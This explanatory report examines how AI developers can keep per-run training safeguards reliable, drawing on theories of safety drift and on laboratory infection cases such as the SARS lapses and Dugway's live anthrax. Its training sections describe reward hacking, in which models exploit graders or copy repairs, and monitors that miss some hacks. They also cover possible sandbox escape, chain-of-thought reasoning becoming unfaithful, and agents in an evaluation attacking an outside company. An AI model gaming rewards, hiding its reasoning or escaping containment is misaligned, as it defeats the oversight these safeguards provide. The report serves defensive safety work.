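# Keeping Safety Procedures Reliable Across Thousands of AI Training Runs

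## Training runs, their safeguards and three ways to apply them

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) model using software that feeds it data or tasks and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. A training run is one launch of this process, whether a small experiment that finishes overnight or the months-long training of a flagship model. Some of developers' precautions are per-run safeguards, which work only if a person or a program applies them to every run. A large AI laboratory has to keep them in place across thousands of runs launched by many people. Biological laboratories and hospitals have struggled for decades to maintain their own repeated precautions, and their experience provides much of the evidence on why such precautions lapse and what keeps them going.

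### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, gives the model further examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL), another form, has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most per-run safeguards concern RL, because during RL the model takes actions such as running commands, editing files and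 clicking buttons.

An RL environment is a task with its tools and scoring, though some developers use "environment" only for the surroundings and "task" for the instruction and scoring. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them environments, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model receives a table of raw sales data and an instruction to summarise revenue by region. It clicks and types to produce an answer, and a grader compares that answer with a reference solution. The grader is the reward function, the code or grading model that turns an attempt into a score.

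The model attempts the same task many times, and the training software compares the scores. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the update makes the successful approach more likely next time. Identical scores provide no basis for an update, so several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks on which at least one attempt in 64 or 128 succeeds.

The weights move towards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the task's designer intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program until its tests pass can earn full marks by finding a later version of the program and copying the repair from it. This is reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as models converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and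 one said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and gave an argument for it. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

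Those intermediate lines are valuable for safety mainly because people and monitoring software can read them. In an experiment with programming tasks, OpenAI gave a monitor access to a model's chain of thought as well as its actions, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model had discovered two such tricks that affected nearly all of its environments. Still, the chain of thought is imperfect evidence. In *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It defends the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it.

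### Why one model takes many runs

The run that produces a named model comes after a long search for the right design, data mixture and dozens of settings. Researchers try each option on a small scale first because that takes less compute. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the company's routine. Its researchers change one thing at a time so they can tell which change helped, which means that every idea needs at least one run. A typical test trained a small model for about a day and a half on eight chips. The team ruled out changes that did harm at that scale and wanted a longer trial before trusting any that helped.

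Hugging Face ran more than 100 of these tests for SmolLM3, a model small enough to fit on a phone. The tests and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Larger companies lean even more towards experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over roughly the following year. The estimates have wide margins of error, and some of the remaining money went on work other than training, such as generating artificial data. But they are consistent with Hugging Face's detailed account, in which most runs are small and researchers discard most of the resulting models. A whole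 team can watch a flagship run, but nobody can give that much attention to the hundredth variation on an experiment.

### Five safeguards that every run needs

The first safeguard is isolation from outside systems. During training, developers run the model's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment that should have no route to the internet or to the company's other machines. If one run lacks isolation, its model can reach and damage systems that nobody intended it to touch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also requires isolation for any software that a model's output could compromise while the software is processing it. Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes in setting up its own sandbox could let a model as skilled as Mythos Preview escape.

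Monitoring has to be switched on. A monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reviews the attempts a model makes during training and flags the suspicious ones. If it is off during one run, training can reinforce cheating, or something worse, without anyone at the developer knowing. Monitors also miss things when they are on. When Anthropic tested a key component of its system on a set of realistic reward hacks, the component detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. One of the others was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

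Someone also has to review the environments before the run uses them. Anthropic reviews environments for opportunities for reward hacking and for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring. This review found many faults in time to fix them but missed some others. A run with an unreviewed environment may repeatedly train the model to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

The fourth safeguard is a reward function that cannot read the chain of thought. If a grader marks down any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by ceasing to cheat or by ceasing to mention it, and the developer cannot tell which from the scores. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this kind of optimisation might make the reasoning a less faithful reflection of how the model reaches its decisions. So if the reward function can read the reasoning in one run, the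 developer has less reason to trust what that model writes afterwards. The barrier is easy to breach by accident, as Anthropic did in about 8 per cent of the RL attempts that trained Mythos Preview. Even an intact barrier does not stop every leak, because people who rate a model's answers may also see its reasoning, and their preferences can influence a grading model that never sees the reasoning itself.

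Finally, the developer has to keep records. Anthropic logs every attempt its models make during reinforcement learning, so that staff can investigate later. If a run leaves no record, nobody can find out afterwards what the model did or what the scoring rewarded. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two safety research organisations, could work from more than a thousand transcripts.

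### When a single miss matters

A researcher might train a small model for a day to compare two settings, note the result and delete the model. If monitoring was off, the laboratory has lost a day's observations. If the records are missing, a colleague cannot check the comparison. If nobody reviewed the environment, the result may be wrong, but the researcher can rerun the experiment.

For monitoring, review and records, one miss in a disposable run usually matters little. Coverage, the share of runs that the safeguard reaches, matters more. A developer that monitors 99 runs in 100 knows nearly as much about its models as one that monitors every run, provided that the unmonitored run is not the flagship and that the gaps do not follow a pattern. The safeguards also back one another up. Anthropic treats monitoring as a further chance to catch faults that its review of environments missed.

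The barrier between the reward function and the chain of thought is harder to repair afterwards, because new models inherit from earlier ones. Developers often start a new run from the weights of an earlier one. Barber and Denain report that developers also reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised training. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from those of still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

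One run with a breached barrier could therefore compromise a whole line of models, if its weights or transcripts are used to build the next one. Deleting the faulty run would not help once later models had learned from it. The strength of this effect is unclear, and Anthropic does not know whether its own accident changed how Mythos Preview reasons. A flaw in an environment can affect later models in the same way, when cheating is counted as success and included in the training examples. In that case investigators can at least search the transcripts for cheating, but they have less to search for if a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

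A single failure to isolate a run can also be enough to cause harm, whether or not anybody keeps the model, because the damage happens outside the run and stopping the run does not undo it. The size of the run is a poor guide to this danger. If isolation fails during a one-hour experiment on a laboratory's most capable model, that model's full abilities are no longer contained.

Biologists match precautions to danger using biosafety levels, of which US guidelines define four. Level 1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for agents of moderate risk. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections, and level 4 is for those that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease with no known treatment. Each level prescribes working practices, safety equipment and building features. AI developers borrowed the idea for their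 own tiers of safeguards, which become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes protecting a model's weights against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. A level sets the precautions that a piece of work requires, but it does not ensure that people carry them out.

### Checklists, automated checks and enforcement by infrastructure

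A developer can apply a safeguard in three broad ways, and seat belts in cars illustrate all three. The first is a checklist, a written list of steps that a person carries out and confirms. In a car, this might be a dashboard card that lists "belts fastened" among the things to do before setting off. The second is an automated check, in which software tests for a fault and reports it but leaves the response to people. Most cars have a sensor and a chime that work this way, and the driver can ignore them. The third is enforcement by infrastructure, as in a car that will not start until the driver has fastened the belt.

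Enforcement by infrastructure means building a system so that a training run cannot start or continue unless the safeguard is in place. The control that blocks the run is called a hard stop and, unlike a warning, cannot be dismissed.

AI laboratories already use methods similar to all three. Hugging Face's playbook sets ground rules for everyone who runs experiments, such as testing every change however small. These rules are close to a checklist, though the playbook includes no instruction to tick them off. Anthropic runs automated checks on new infrastructure code. For example, if two machines should not be able to exchange network traffic, a test confirms that they cannot. Anthropic also enforces some security rules outright. Employees' devices run only software that it has approved in advance, and a request for access to model weights needs a second employee's approval.

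Enforcement covers only what the machine can sense. A driver who resents the seat belt can buckle it and then sit on it, and the car will start. This is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the work done that avoids the control. A checklist can include things that no sensor detects, such as whether a child's belt is twisted, but it works only if somebody looks.

The same software can also be either an automated check or a hard stop. Anthropic's network test is an automated check if a failure only produces a report. It becomes a hard stop if it is connected to the system that launches runs, so that a failure prevents the launch. Whether a test that a developer describes as "required" is a check or a hard stop depends on what happens to the run when the test fails and who can override it.

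## Theories of why repeated precautions lapse

Suppose a laboratory launches 5,000 training runs in a year and applies a per-run safeguard correctly 999 times in 1,000. On average, five runs will go without it. If the misses are independent, the chance that every run has the safeguard is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, which leaves a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one miss. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the laboratory would have to reduce its miss rate to about one run in 500,000.

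The calculation also assumes that reliability holds steady. Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have given several reasons to expect it to fall as a precaution becomes routine, while other researchers point to organisations where it apparently has not fallen.

### Pressure towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces lapses to the pressures of ordinary work. Written instructions always leave people some freedom over how and when to do a job, within three limits: the business fails if the work costs too much, the staff cannot cope if it takes too much effort, and there is an accident if it becomes too careless. Managers push away from the first limit by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier methods. Both movements bring the work closer to an accident. People keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen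 compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas, and they tend to keep the ones that save time or effort.

Layers of protection make this migration hard to see. A hazardous plant usually has several defences, so a lapse in one has no visible effect. The safety of a shortcut then depends on whether other people have weakened the other defences. A researcher might think it reasonable to skip the review of an RL environment because monitoring will catch any cheating, while a colleague thinks it reasonable to turn monitoring down because every environment has been reviewed.

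Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business, each trying to save money, had made separate decisions about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen argues that if somebody had prevented the final error, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

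That last claim is almost impossible to disprove, since nobody can rerun the voyage. Other parts of the model are easier to test. Compliance should fall fastest where a step is slow, deadlines are tight and skipping the step goes unnoticed. It should rise during a safety campaign and fall afterwards, because Rasmussen holds that a campaign works only while it keeps up a counter-pressure. If staff kept up a tedious precaution for years with no visible benefit and no such pressure, that would be strong evidence against the model.

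Rasmussen's main evidence comes from court reports on disasters, including the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl reactor explosion. Rasmussen also cites studies of nuclear operators who modified their instructions during normal work. Those studies show that people depart from rules when nothing has gone wrong, but not that the departures tend to move towards danger.

### How a departure becomes the standard

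People under the pressures in Rasmussen's account may know that they are cutting corners. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard while believing that they are meeting it. She based the idea on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

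Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design allowed for no damage to them. When damage appeared, engineers investigated, found an explanation, made a repair and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle's safe return from its next flight seemed to confirm their judgement, and they compared later damage with what they had already accepted. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a survey of this family of theories, reports damage on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. NASA managers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", as Vaughan put it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

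Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how warnings about O-ring damage lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage happened so often that it looked normal. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule discouraged long investigations of ambiguous problems, although NASA did stop flights for obvious threats such as a cracked fuel duct. Senior reviewers could not correct the error because they relied on analysis from the same project teams that had accepted the damage. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how everybody knew about the O-rings but the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was.

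On this account, NASA's staff took comfort from having obeyed every rule, but following procedure offered little protection. An AI developer could repeat the pattern by approving a series of exceptions to a safeguard, each only slightly broader than the one before.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from foam that broke off the fuel tank. The repetition supports the theory, but less than it seems to, because Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, and that board drew the comparison with Challenger. A fairer test would cover every anomaly that an organisation recorded, including those it repaired and those that never led to harm. If the theory is right, teams loosen their standards after harmless anomalies more often than they tighten them. An accident report cannot show how often each happens, because it works backwards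 from the one anomaly that ended in disaster.

### Practice that leaves the written procedure behind

In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigations found no culprit. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

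Planners write procedures to coordinate several groups, but most days the groups barely depend on one another, so each adapts the procedure to its own work. The adaptations succeed and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job, while the written procedure stays the same. This drift causes problems when the groups suddenly do depend on one another, because each expects the others to be following the original rules.

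Practical drift may leave no written record, unlike Vaughan's process, which leaves signed decisions. An auditor who reads a laboratory's approved exceptions could discover that its standards have slipped, but not that everyone has stopped using a launch procedure. To discover that, the auditor would have to compare the written procedure with what people do. Snook's theory predicts that the gap between the two will grow with time since the last joint exercise or incident, and will be widest where groups seldom have to rely on each other. It would count against the theory if teams still followed a written procedure closely after years of working separately without incident.

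Snook built the theory on one accident, and other theories fit that accident too. Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the same shootdown as a failure of control at each level of the military organisation. One case is not enough to choose between the two accounts, because supporters of each can find supporting facts in it.

*Rasmussen and practical drift* discusses a more general objection from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents, but investigators search hardest after an accident, find departures and treat them as causes. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further, arguing that drift usually leads to success because people learn to handle conditions that the procedure's writers did not foresee. Dekker's objection is strong against any list of violations taken from an accident report. It is weaker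 against the claim that people's sense of danger changes over time, because experiments can test that claim without waiting for a disaster.

### What people learn from safe runs

A precaution often takes a small, certain effort to guard against a rare, large loss. A researcher who spends ten minutes checking the isolation of each run almost never sees the benefit. In experiments on decisions from experience, people make choices after learning the odds from outcomes they have lived through.

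Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices involving rare outcomes. In one, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble. The others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons, one for each option, as often as they liked before choosing, and 72 per cent of them took it.

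The typical student who sampled pressed the buttons only 15 times across the six problems, and a small sample tends to contain too few rare events. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option that produces a rare event 10 per cent of the time. About 392 of them see the event less often than that, while 323 see it more often.

If a harm strikes with probability *p* in each training run, the chance of getting through *k* runs without it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* gives the resulting rule that most samples miss the event entirely when *k* is below log(0.5)/log(1 − *p*). That limit is 13 runs for a harm that strikes once in 20 runs, and 692 for one that strikes once in 1,000. A researcher who has launched 600 runs has therefore probably never seen the rarer harm, even though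 a laboratory with 5,000 runs should expect to have seen it five times. Unless staff hear about those five cases, most will conclude from their own experience that the precaution is unnecessary.

Experiencing the harm personally does not make people steadily cautious either. In experiments that Erev reviews, people were most likely to take a gamble three rounds after it had caused them a large loss, and least likely 11 to 16 rounds after.

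*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* criticizes these experiments because the people in them differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it. A student who never saw the loss while sampling had no reason to fear it. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, dealt with this by telling everybody the odds. Their participants chose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half were warned about the loss at the start and half after 50 rounds. In the last 50 rounds, when everyone had the same warning, those warned late chose the risky button 19 per cent more often.

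That difference was only weakly significant in the first experiment, but the effect held across a series of five. The risky button also paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was reasonable. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory should explain a safeguard before a researcher's first run, since the same explanation may have less effect after hundreds of uneventful runs.

This theory depends far less on hindsight than the accounts of drift, because the experimenters assigned people to conditions before anyone knew the outcome. Its weakness is that the experiments were unlike real work, since the participants were mostly students playing alone for small sums, with no professional duty. The theory would fail for AI training if experienced researchers who had never encountered a harm skipped precautions no more often than well-briefed newcomers.

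### Small penalties, applied often

Most people who break a rule every day learn from experience that they will not be caught, so rare, severe punishments may not deter them. The case for such punishments seems stronger in studies that ask a single question about hypothetical money, where people fear rare losses. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites one in which 83 per cent preferred to lose 5 for certain rather than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

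Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, propose punishing every violation the enforcer can see, lightly and at once. They assume the enforcer has limited time. Suppose four people each lose 2 points by obeying a rule, the fine for breaking it is 3 points, and a supervisor can fine only one person per round. If all four break the rule and the supervisor picks one at random, each expects to lose three quarters of a point, so each does better by breaking it. If three obey, the fourth is certain to lose 3 points by breaking the rule and does better by obeying. Either habit therefore sustains itself once the group has it. They propose concentrating the supervisor's effort at the beginning, so that the group settles into obeying.

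Erev and colleagues tested this on 80 students in groups of four over 200 rounds. Some groups faced one randomly placed fine per round, while others faced continuous fines, with each of the first 200 violations fined. The students broke the rule in 67 per cent of choices under random fines and in 8 per cent under continuous fines. Groups under continuous fines also received fewer fines, about 56 per group compared with more than 190.

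A follow-up field trial covered seven university exams, each split between two rooms. In one room the supervisors drew up a seating plan at the start, which would help to prove a serious case of cheating later. In the other they waited 50 minutes to draw it up, which left them free to warn students early. In all seven exams, students reported less cheating in the room where the supervisors waited. The trial measured students' impressions rather than actual cheating, and nobody recorded how many warnings the supervisors gave.

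The advantage of continuous punishment over random fines depends on how many violations are detected. In a simulation that raised the fine to compensate for missed violations, continuous punishment held violations to 29 per cent when the enforcer detected three in ten, against 62 per cent for random fines. When the enforcer detected only one in ten, the figures were 54 and 60 per cent. A launch system that notices missing monitoring and delays the researcher by two minutes would easily detect enough violations for the method to work, but an annual audit of a few dozen runs would not. *Big Data without Big Brothers* argues more generally for using technology to catch minor violations before they grow into serious ones.

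Simply informing people may achieve little. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* reports an experiment on pandemic precautions in which participants made the responsible choice 9 per cent of the time with no policy, 9 per cent with an alert system and 85 per cent with constant enforcement.

Evidence from workplaces is less consistent. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* reports that several studies found enforcement worked better with high penalties than with low ones. It also describes a US study that linked fewer deaths to inspections and advice rather than to higher average penalties. The conflict may come partly from comparing companies, which can budget for a fine, with individuals, who dislike an immediate rebuke.

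Penalizing a shortcut can also backfire. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, offered people one safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax made people safer, but a heavy one made them less safe. Similarly, an onerous check on the official way to launch a training run might push researchers at an AI lab to a workaround with no checks.

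### Organisations that seem to stay careful

Some organisations have done dangerous work for a long time without failing, which suggests that routine does not always wear precautions away. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of them, including US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes their habits. Staff treat a near miss as evidence of a fault rather than proof that the defences work. They distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, practise recovering from errors and, in a crisis, let the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank.

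These habits would counteract the mechanisms in the other theories. Close attention to near misses gives people experience of the rare event without the harm. Watching front-line work reveals gaps between practice and the written procedure while they are still small.

Critics object that the researchers picked organisations with excellent records and asked what they had in common, when organisations with poor records may share the same habits. A good record can also be luck. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and a researcher choosing cases by their safety record in 1985 might well have included NASA. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), studied the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental war, and found a series of alarming near misses. Snook describes the Black Hawk shootdown as an accident in a highly reliable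 organisation.

The same criticism applies in reverse to the drift theories, which were developed from studies of disasters. To test either side's claims, researchers would have to rate an organisation's habits first and then count its later lapses. Measurements of compliance during routine work come closer to this than either set of case studies, because they are taken before the outcome is known. Even if the high-reliability researchers are right, the organisations they studied had years of drill and fairly settled procedures, which an AI laboratory that rewrites its training software every few weeks does not have.

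### When one fault reaches hundreds of runs

The calculation of five misses in 5,000 runs assumed that misses were independent, but Rasmussen doubts that serious failures are. A deadline that leads one researcher to skip a review will probably lead others to skip it in the same week. Software can link failures even more tightly, because researchers who start new runs by copying a template of settings also copy its mistakes.

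Suppose the 5,000 runs come from ten templates, each used for 500 runs, and each template has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving out the safeguard. The expected number of misses is still five, but the chance of any miss falls from 99.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a template does leave out the safeguard, all 500 of its runs lose it together, which is called a common-cause failure.

For isolation, scattered errors are a greater worry than a shared fault, because at least one is almost certain to happen. For monitoring, a shared fault is worse, because 500 unwatched runs of the same kind could leave a whole category of behaviour unobserved. However, a single repair to a shared fault can correct every future copy.

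Copying templates also weakens backup safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, both will fail in about one run in a million. If one line in a template can switch both off, they can fail together far more often. A check copied along with the template can be removed by the same edit as the safeguard it tests, so it needs to run somewhere the template cannot change. A long record of successful runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 500 runs from one template test its settings only once and provide almost no evidence about the next template.

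## Case histories of laboratory-acquired infections

Since 1897, scientists have published reports of infections caught in laboratories, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. Work with dangerous microbes depends on precautions that staff repeat for every vial and every batch, so these reports may contain the lapses that the theories predict. They also show how long a lapse can last before anybody notices.

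### What the surveys counted

The American microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections. They could link only 16 per cent to a known accident, often a needle injury or culture sucked into the mouth through a pipette. In most of the other cases, they knew that somebody had worked with a microbe and then caught it, but not how. Pike kept collecting cases into the 1970s, and *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* gives the eventual total as 4,079.

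Stuart Blacksell and colleagues later reviewed infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 cases involving 51 pathogens, with eight deaths, and attributed 69.3 per cent to procedural errors by staff, as *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports. Sulkin and Pike's much lower figure, 16 per cent, is the share attributed to accidents, which someone has to notice when they happen, whereas an investigator can attribute an infection to procedural error later, after learning how the laboratory usually worked.

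Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures even when nobody falls ill. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) counted 322 exposure incidents affecting 668 people. Nine of the incidents led to infections. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. That fits the idea that people grow less careful after years without an accident, though experienced staff may simply do more of the dangerous work. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) found that the most common type of incident that year involved needles and other sharp objects.

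### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a dangerous lung infection caused by a coronavirus. Health authorities stopped the 2003 epidemic by that summer, but laboratories kept stocks of the virus, and within a year it had infected laboratory staff in three cities.

On 23 August 2003 a doctoral student worked on West Nile virus in a level 3 laboratory at Singapore's Environmental Health Institute. By the evening of 26 August he had a fever, and tests later showed that he had SARS. The institute normally studied diseases carried by insects, but since April it had also been growing the SARS virus in the same laboratory. The frozen sample the student had used contained both viruses, and an 11-member panel that investigated the case concluded that contamination in the laboratory had most likely infected him (Della-Porta and colleagues, *Biosafety and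 SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003*).

Staff failed at a repeated step, keeping the two viruses apart. Poor records made the failure hard to see. The institute's manual referred to a daily record of the laboratory's use, but staff kept none. The panel established that live SARS virus had been in the room two days before the student's visit, but could not establish whether it was there on the day of the visit. Staff did not always wear the required protective equipment, and nobody kept a central list of the viruses in the freezers.

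All this had gone on during four months of SARS work and came to light because the student fell ill. He was not admitted to hospital until a week after he first saw a doctor. He infected nobody else. The panel recommended a daily checklist of date, time, name and air pressure, a computerised inventory of viruses, and training that tested competence. The institute stopped its high-containment work until it had met the recommendations, according to Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency in *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003).

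In Taipei that December, a scientist caught SARS after cleaning up spilled waste in a level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind. The lapse occurred while the scientist was responding to an accident rather than doing routine work, and it was again discovered because someone fell ill.

Before the 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing, staff at the National Institute of Virology treated SARS virus in a level 3 laboratory to inactivate it, so that it could not infect anyone. They then used it in a general laboratory where no one was known to have worked with live SARS virus. Two researchers caught SARS from incompletely inactivated samples and passed it on outside the laboratory, causing several more infections and one death, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

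Investigators at the time were less certain. Infection Control Today reported that, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), the workers' infections coincided with their use of the treated virus, but other explanations remained possible. Staff had used the material several times in the early months of the year, so they may have relied on a faulty treatment for weeks. WHO recommended further work to verify that the treatment killed the virus. Ideally, a laboratory that depends on such a treatment would verify it before the first sample leaves containment.

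### Anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Ten years later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had trouble with the same step, this time with the bacterium that causes anthrax, which can survive for years as a tough, dormant spore. According to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, on 5 June 2014 a CDC scientist prepared extracts of eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, for a machine that identifies species quickly. The samples were going to level 2 laboratories, where people would treat them as harmless, so the scientist had to kill the bacteria first. To test whether the treatment had worked, the laboratory put some of the material on a plate where surviving bacteria could grow.

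On 13 June, after the samples had left, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the anthrax plate. CDC explained that the samples had been treated for 24 hours and the material on the plate for only 10 minutes, so the growth did not prove that the samples were live. But CDC could no longer be sure that they were dead. CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported that CDC monitored about 75 staff and gave them antibiotics.

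The laboratory had released the samples before its test could give a conclusive result, and no one noticed the mistake for eight days. Afterwards CDC halted transfers out of its level 3 and level 4 laboratories and set up a group to decide when each laboratory could resume them. The federal government also ordered a safety stand-down. Yet a few months later CDC disclosed that Ebola virus had gone from one of its level 4 laboratories to a level 2 laboratory. A congressman complained about this in *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2015), a hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The hearing was about a much longer failure at an Army laboratory.

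### Twelve years of live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied dead anthrax spores to laboratories developing detectors, diagnostic tests and protective equipment. Dead spores are useful because they keep the outer shell that detectors must identify. Dugway's staff exposed each batch of live spores to gamma radiation, then tried to grow a small sample. If nothing grew, they issued a document called a death certificate, and the batch was ready to ship.

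Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway certified 86 batches in this way, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Staff retested the 33 batches still in stock with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

The killing step was weak because the radiation dose did not match the batch. Laboratories choose a dose using a kill curve, a graph of experimental results showing how many spores survive different amounts of radiation. All four Defense Department laboratories that produced dead anthrax routinely worked outside the conditions tested in those experiments. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce took this to mean that they were irradiating too many spores at once. A given dose kills a proportion of the spores, so more survive in a larger batch. For example,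 a dose that spares one spore in a billion leaves about one survivor in a batch of a billion, but about a thousand in a batch of a trillion. David Hassell, the Defense Department official responsible for biological defence, told the committee that investigators would ask whether staff had gradually moved outside the tested range, which would make this a case of drift.

The test should have caught the surviving spores, but Dugway tested only 5 per cent of each batch, the smallest share at any of the four laboratories, and started the test very soon after irradiation. Damaged spores may need time to recover before they grow, so an early test can miss them. According to the department's own review, quoted in CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, the test was a more important failure than the radiation.

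The small size of the portion would have been a serious handicap by itself. If 10 live spores remained, scattered at random through the batch, the chance that a 5 per cent portion contained none of them would be 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. With 45 live spores, it would still be about 10 per cent. These figures assume that every live spore in the portion grows in time for somebody to see it.

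The dose and the test were both weak, but clean test results gave staff a reason to trust the dose, and that trust left them little reason to question the results. They did have warnings. About 20 per cent of the irradiated samples failed Dugway's own test, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Federal News Network. Staff irradiated the failed batches again. Daniel Sosin of CDC told the committee that staff should have seen the failures as evidence that the method had too little margin for safety.

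A simple calculation supports Sosin. If every batch still held four live spores after irradiation, a perfect test of a 5 per cent portion would fail only about 19 per cent of the batches. The test would seem to staff to be working, because it caught an occasional bad batch, but every batch that passed would also contain live spores. The number of live spores surely varied more between batches at Dugway, but a test that samples so little of each batch and still finds so many failures must be missing others.

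In April 2007 Dugway shipped anthrax certified as dead, but the outside laboratory that received it found live spores. The inspector general of the US health department concluded that Dugway had ignored a positive result from its own test. The inspector general sent a letter telling Dugway to correct its practices but imposed no fine, because a fine on a federal laboratory would only move public money around. After CDC's accident in 2014, the Defense Department did not tell its laboratories to check their methods of killing anthrax.

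A private company exposed the problem in May 2015. Dugway had sent the company, which was competing for a contract to supply detectors, a sample as a blind test, without a death certificate. The company tried to grow the sample to make sure that it was dead. BuzzFeed News reported that it ran this test only because the certificate was missing. The other laboratories had certificates, and apart from the 2007 case there is little sign that they checked their samples.

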